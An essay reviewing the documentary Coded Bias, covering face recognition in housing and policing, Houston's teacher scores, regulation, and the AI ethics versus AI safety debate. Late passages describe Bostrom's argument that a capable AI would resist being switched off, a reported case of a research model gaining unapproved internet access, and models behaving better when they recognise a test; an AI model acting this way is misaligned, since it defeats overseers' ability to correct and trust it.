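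The owner of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brownsville, Brooklyn, wanted to put face recognition at the entrances. Tenants already had to use key fobs and live under cameras, and they told Buolamwini that management sent them photographs of themselves, circled and annotated, when it thought they had broken a rule. One tenant asked why the landlord had chosen a mostly Black and brown building rather than his building in Lower Manhattan, where the rent was about $5,000 a month. These objections do not depend on error rates, because software that recognised every tenant perfectly would have made the photographs easier to produce.

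The apartments were rent-stabilised, so the landlord needed a state agency's approval for the change, and tenants could object to it there. More than 130 did. The landlord withdrew the application in November 2019. In 2021 New York City passed the Tenant Data Privacy Act, which makes landlords get consent before collecting biometric data for entry systems and limits how long they can keep it. The law is weaker than the state ban the tenants wanted, but it also helps people in buildings where nobody organises.

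In the Houston case, the school district scored teachers with a value-added model, which predicts pupils' test results from their earlier ones and attributes the difference between predicted and actual results to the teacher. If a class was expected to average 70 and averaged 66, the shortfall counted against the teacher, after statistical adjustments. The software company SAS kept the method secret. Daniel Santos had years of excellent evaluations from people who had watched him teach, but the model rated him a bad teacher. Some of his colleagues lost their jobs.

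The teachers' union sued in 2014. In 2017 a federal magistrate judge rejected several of its claims but ruled that the due process claim could go to trial, because teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district had admitted that correcting one teacher's data would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's score. It settled that October, agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify, and paid the union's legal costs. A speaker in the film overstates the ruling, saying a judge found that the teachers' right to due process had been violated.

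The same speaker wonders why the Houston ruling does not apply to every secret algorithm. One reason is that the case never reached a final judgment. Another is that the constitutional right to due process binds public bodies, not banks or private employers.

In Philadelphia, the woman on high-risk probation asked her probation officer to consider her job and her four years at home since prison. The officer told her that nothing could counteract the score. A campaigner points out that weekly reporting could have caused her to lose her job, which would have made the high-risk prediction more likely to come true.

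All these people had trouble getting a decision reconsidered, and their cases are good evidence of how that happens, but very little evidence of how often. Kantayya found them through campaigners, lawyers and news stories, sources that rarely feature tenants who like the new door or teachers who got a fair score. Big Brother Watch learned about the schoolboy because its staff were standing near the van. The police's stories of captured offenders have the same weakness. Measuring the harm would require taking a random sample of stops or scores, checking how each turned out, and comparing the results with decisions people made without the software.

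### China's social credit system

The film's account of China is its least reliable part. A speaker says that every citizen has a social credit score, and that what people say about the Communist Party affects their own score and those of their friends and family. Specialists describe a much more fragmented system. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese law, concluded in *China's Social Credit System* (2018) that it was better understood as an ecosystem of related initiatives than as a single integrated machine for social control.

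When Kantayya was filming, China's social credit system consisted largely of official records and blacklists, much of it concerned companies, and it did not give every citizen a national score. People on the most notorious blacklist had failed to obey court judgments, often over debts, and could be barred from buying plane or high-speed rail tickets. A few local governments experimented with points for residents, and a private company, Sesame Credit, scored customers of the payment service Alipay. Western reports often described all of these as a single, all-encompassing score.

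China's police do watch people through cameras on a huge scale, so the film's alarm has some basis. But another speaker claims that the main difference from the United States is that China is open about its scoring. The two countries may actually be alike in this respect, since both had many separate lists and scores, and people often struggled to find out what was in them.

### What to do about it, and what governments did

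Three large companies acted before Congress did. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition. Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for a year and later extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it. These were substantial concessions, especially from Amazon, which had defended police use the year before. But specialist suppliers kept selling face recognition. London's cameras used software from the Japanese company NEC, so the halts did not affect them.

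Bans best fit the claim that even accurate surveillance is harmful. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville adopted theirs in 2019, but a city's ban applies only within that city. In late 2026 some of the liveliest American disputes were over cameras that read number plates. Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026) reports that Bath, Maine, voted 8–1 to ban them and that four officers elsewhere had faced charges or resigned over misuse of the data. These cameras don't depend on skin colour, so the disputes are a fairly clean test of whether people object to tracking itself, and some clearly do.

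Congress did not enact the moratorium that Buolamwini had requested in 2019. Massanari had criticised the film for ending on legislation when Congress had "neither the expertise nor the political will", and she was largely right. WSWS went further, complaining that the film never mentions capitalism or military AI and that its remedy amounts to making surveillance legal. This is only half fair. O'Neil asks who owns the code, another speaker describes how intrusive technology reaches poor neighbourhoods first, and the Brooklyn tenants want a ban. But WSWS does identify a gap, since a law requiring fair scores would still leave the landlord owning the building and the employer choosing the software. The tenants won because they organised and rent rules gave them some power over the landlord's decision.

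O'Neil proposes an "FDA for algorithms", named after the US agency that approves medicines. A company would have to show, before release, that a system that could deprive people of their liberty, livelihood or money was lawful and fair and worked for society as well as for its owner. The proposal fits the Houston case well, because a regulator could have asked whether the scores measured teaching and whether teachers could challenge them. It fits the London case less well, because a watchlist camera could pass every test of accuracy and fairness and the regulator would still have to decide how much surveillance is acceptable, a question that is more political than technical.

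The film also calls America a "wild west", which overstates the lack of regulation for some kinds of scoring. Charlotte Burrows, a former head of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, points out in *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues) that hiring software must already comply with civil rights law. But rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them, let alone how.

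Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, the member state's own law must authorise it, and police normally need prior approval from a judge or independent authority. Most of London's theft arrests would fall outside these exceptions.

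British judges have looked at whether police follow clear rules. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police's policy did not make clear enough who could go on a watchlist or where cameras could go. Thompson and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch then challenged London's rewritten policy and lost. The High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) explains that the policy limits cameras to crime hotspots, protection of major events and sites, and places where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. Rowley called the ruling an important victory, but it was narrow because the claimants had not argued that the cameras were disproportionate or that the force had breached its equality duty. The judges also stressed that they were not assessing the technology's merits. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*,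 Page (2026) likewise thinks the way the case was framed left significant questions unanswered.

Parliament will have to take up some of them. In November 2026 the Home Office announced a law specifically on police face recognition, with independent bias testing and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force using the technology. The law would meet several of the film's demands, but its central limit looks loose. Police could use the cameras when they believe wanted people "could be present in an area", which in a city the size of London is true of most busy streets. The government is also paying to triple the number of camera vans, and 100 London officers have begun a six-month trial of checking suspects' faces by phone without their consent. Permanent cameras are due on Oxford Street in December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), before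 the new law is in place.

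## The film in the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

Wrongful stops, secret teacher scores and cameras at tenants' front doors are typical concerns of AI ethics, a community of researchers and campaigners who work on how AI systems already in use discriminate, enable surveillance and concentrate power. The AI safety community tries to prevent severe harm from highly capable AI, including humans losing control of it. Some of its members worry most about existential risk (x-risk), the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

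The labels are rough, since some people work on both and much safety research has nothing to do with extinction. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the technical side of AI safety to a 2016 list of five problems. One is software that earns its reward by cheating. Another is software that fails when conditions differ from those in its training, which describes Buolamwini's mirror quite well.

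Roytburg and Miller also describe a dispute over priorities. Ethics researchers complain that the focus on speculative disasters takes money and attention from people already suffering harm, while engineers complain that calls for justice are too vague to build anything from. *Gender Shades* is a good answer to the engineers' complaint, since it identified a specific error for three companies to fix.

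### The film's view of robots

The dispute became prominent in 2023. ChatGPT had made AI widely discussed, and in May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Kantayya's film, finished three years earlier, already favored the ethics side. Between clips from *The Terminator* and *Star Wars*, Broussard dismisses robots that take over the world and think like people as "all totally imaginary". She explains that only narrow AI exists, meaning software built for one kind of task. Discussing the chatbot Tay, a speaker insists that this is "not the movie where the robots go evil all by themselves", because people had taught Tay to be abusive. Another thinks "What will the powerful do to us with the AI?" is a more important question than what AI will do on its own.

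*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) traces this argument to a 2016 *Nature* article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, published four years before Kantayya's film.

A speaker in the film also voices one of the safety community's main worries, explaining that machine learning makes errors "that we don't really understand" and is a black box even to its programmers. Calling these systems "just math" is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

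### Petrov's false alarm

The film's closing story would suit a documentary about existential risk. In the PBS version, a speaker recounts that Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, told nobody about an apparent American attack. He supposedly reasoned that if his own country was about to die, it need not kill everyone else too. The speaker concludes that a machine that always follows its programming can do very inhuman things.

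Writers on existential risk were using the story of Stanislav Petrov before the film did. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, gave Petrov a posthumous $50,000 award in 2018. Tegmark (2018), in *$50,000 Award to Stanislav Petrov for helping avert WWIII*, praised "his decision to ignore algorithms". LessWrong's *Petrov Day* describes a yearly commemoration on that forum, where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. Since 2019, the commemoration has included giving users the power to take down the front page for a day. *Petrov Day is September 26* offers a ritual meant to make existential risk "emotionally salient". Nothing suggests that Kantayya took the story from these writers.

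Their accounts also correct the film, in which Petrov believes the attack is real and chooses mercy. According to Tegmark, Petrov told his commanders that it was a false alarm. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, agrees and explains in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast why Petrov doubted the evidence. The satellite system was new, a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and the ground radars saw nothing. Petrov told the BBC that if he had passed the warning on, "nobody would have said a word against it" (*Stanislav Petrov*).

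The true version of Petrov's story makes a better case for human oversight, because Petrov used knowledge that the warning system lacked. But that case may be weaker for newer software. Scharre's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that a language model might also know enough about strategy and the stakes to doubt the warning. The danger in the film is machines too simple to disobey. A machine that can judge when to disobey could also do so when it shouldn't, which is closer to what the safety community fears.

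### The case against talk of extinction

Buolamwini addresses existential risk in her book *Unmasking AI*, which MIT Technology Review excerpted as *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (Buolamwini, 2023). She argues that AI does not need superintelligence to kill people, because police robots, false identifications of suspects and self-driving cars that track pedestrians badly can already endanger lives. She also describes slower harms, using the sociologist Johan Galtung's term "structural violence" for institutions that keep people from meeting basic needs. For example, a clinical formula may rule a patient out for an organ transplant, or screening software may deny a tenant a home. She calls people harmed in these ways "excoded".

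Buolamwini objects to the focus on existential risk because treating hypothetical harms as more important than existing ones diverts resources and lawmakers' attention. She does not oppose precautions against deadly AI, and she wants governments to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which they can do without believing that sentient machines will destroy humanity. She adds that companies that claim to fear their own products could show it by not releasing them.

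That last point is hard for the companies to answer, and many safety advocates make it too. Her claim that existing systems are more dangerous "because they are real" is weaker, since governments also prepare for pandemics that have not started. If a harm has already happened, that is a good reason to believe in it, but it does not settle how much to spend on preventing a worse one.

Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, go further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They compare language models to Magic 8 Balls, which they say can neither understand nor reason, and argue that companies use "junk science" to focus regulators on imaginary threats. Their example is OpenAI's claim that its models could solve problems absent from their training data, a claim nobody could test because the company kept the data secret.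 Meanwhile, they write, the industry relies on contractors who do the traumatic work of labelling toxic material, and employers lay people off and rehire them at lower pay to correct software's mistakes.

Google dismissed Gebru as co-lead of its ethical AI team in December 2020, about three weeks after the film opened online and long after Kantayya had shot it, though the company maintained that she had resigned. They had disagreed over a paper she had written with Bender and others about large language models, the kind of system that later powered ChatGPT. The paper warned of the models' financial cost, environmental impact and tendency to promote racism, according to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026). A speaker in the film had already warned that, because large technology companies fund much AI research, people whose work makes those companies look bad "might not have opportunities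 in the future".

Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna became director of research. In a June 2026 interview, *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana, 2026), Gebru called the field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and said its funding should come from outside companies and the military. She won a Right Livelihood Award that autumn. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of marketing faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves. She called the result "regulatory capture", in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it.

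This may describe some executives, but not the whole safety community. In October 2025 Tegmark's institute publicised a poll in which three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI, with oversight like that of medicines rather than self-regulation. Such oversight is very close to O'Neil's "FDA for algorithms".

Buolamwini has taken *Coded Bias* on a world tour for its fifth anniversary, according to Design Matters' *Dr. Joy Buolamwini*. The host presents the film as being about threats to civil rights and democracy. *AI May Threaten Humanity One Day* (Mollenkamp and Amistoso, 2026) extends the argument about present harms to data centres, contrasting leaders' debates about existential threats with the centres' environmental burden on Black and brown communities.

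### The safety side's case

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the classic argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Engineers might build a system that plans much better than people and give it a goal slightly different from the one they meant. Whatever the goal, the system will achieve more of it with more money and computing power, and less if someone switches it off. So it has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, though nobody programmed it to do either. If it is capable enough to succeed, its makers may never get a chance to correct the mistake. The argument does not require the system to have malice or feelings, so Buolamwini's remarks about "sentient" systems do not address it.

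Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction, an informed opinion rather than a measurement. Safety advocates reply that 5% is far too high. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper answering a *Nature* editorial that had called for an end to doomsday talk, sums up in its title the principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. The principle is sound, but it could justify worrying about almost any frightening story, so the case for concern still depends heavily on evidence that the danger is plausible.

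Many on the AI safety side do not ask people to choose between addressing doomsday risks and addressing present harms. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued that taking those risks seriously is no reason to stop talking about present harms.

### Is AI only a narrow tool?

In January 2020 "narrow AI" fairly described the systems in the film, each of which did one kind of task, such as finding faces or rating teachers in Houston. It poorly describes the leading systems of late 2026, which write software, answer questions on most subjects and carry out long tasks with little supervision. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved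 math's most famous problem* (2026). It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof also answers Hanna and Bender's objection about testing. Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so the model could not have copied the proof from its training data, and outsiders can check it without knowing what that data contained.

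Concerns about what AI might do on its own also look less like science fiction than they did in 2020. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live connection and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The episode is decent evidence that a leading developer can fail to contain a model, but it does not show that the model wanted to escape or could have done much harm.

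Neither event shows whether these systems have experiences. Broussard's phrase "think like human beings" combines ability and consciousness, which now need to be treated separately because a system can solve a famous problem whether or not it is conscious. The software is still literally "just math", but so is a missile's guidance program, so we can infer little from that about how dangerous it is.

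The film's question about the powerful has become more pressing. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that long before a rogue AI is likely to do any particular harm, a "rogue human" using AI will be likely to do it. That human could as easily be a government or a company as a criminal. Bostrom warns that the owners of a very capable system may lose control of it. If they keep control, they will have something far more powerful than a watchlist camera, which makes O'Neil's worry about who owns the code more serious.

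### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Two experiments had only American participants, and the third was half American and half British. Some participants read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

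The doomsday headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where those who had read them rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the many hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

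*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a reply from the safety side, takes the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". They are good evidence against one version of the claim, that frightening headlines make the public stop caring about bias. But Buolamwini's complaint was about resources and legislative attention, which are limited, so devoting them to one danger leaves less for the other even if people rate both as serious. The experiments also measured reactions to only a handful of headlines, not the effect of reading them for years, as the public has.

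There is less evidence about governments. In 2023 the White House and Downing Street took up existential risk from AI, and Britain held a summit on AI safety, but this doesn't show that present harms received less attention as a result. At least one law, the EU's AI Act, covers both, restricting police use of facial recognition and regulating the most capable general-purpose models. Finding out whether concern about one draws attention from the other would require tracking budgets, staff and parliamentary time over several years.

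### How far the two communities work together

In their papers, AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly ignore each other. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model classify 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and checked some of its answers themselves. Of these papers, 95.4% fell into a category they call disengagement. Only 32 set out to discredit the other side, and 59 seriously tried to join the two fields' concerns. Only 1.5% of ethics papers were confrontational, though that was about four times the rate for safety papers.

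Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their count cannot show intent. A paper on face recognition may leave out runaway AI simply because that is not its subject. The count seems to reflect separate specialties more than conflict between the two fields.

Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI ethics or AI safety. But they also classed 51% of the authors with at least two papers as mixed, because their work matched keywords from both fields, so the two fields are less separate than they appear from the first figure. They count support for a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI research as common ground, which is generous, since Gebru, Bender and their co-authors publicly criticised the letter for distracting from present harms.

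Differences in method may partly explain the divide between the two fields. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers from both fields and found that technical researchers collaborated less across disciplines and tended to value research on human subjects less. They recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the fields together, so researchers elsewhere may well be more divided.

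Auditing is one of the more promising areas for cooperation, since both communities have reason to distrust a company's evaluation of its own systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers were developing bias tests and standard documentation for models, while safety researchers were developing risk assessments and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Roytburg and Miller suggest that safety researchers' techniques for examining a model's inner workings could also support the audits that ethics researchers want.

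Language models are harder to audit than face classifiers, because a capable language model can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it, which a face classifier cannot do. Access can also be harder to get. Buolamwini and Gebru could test commercial products as any customer might, but outsiders can test an unreleased model from a company like OpenAI only if the company agrees or a law compels it.
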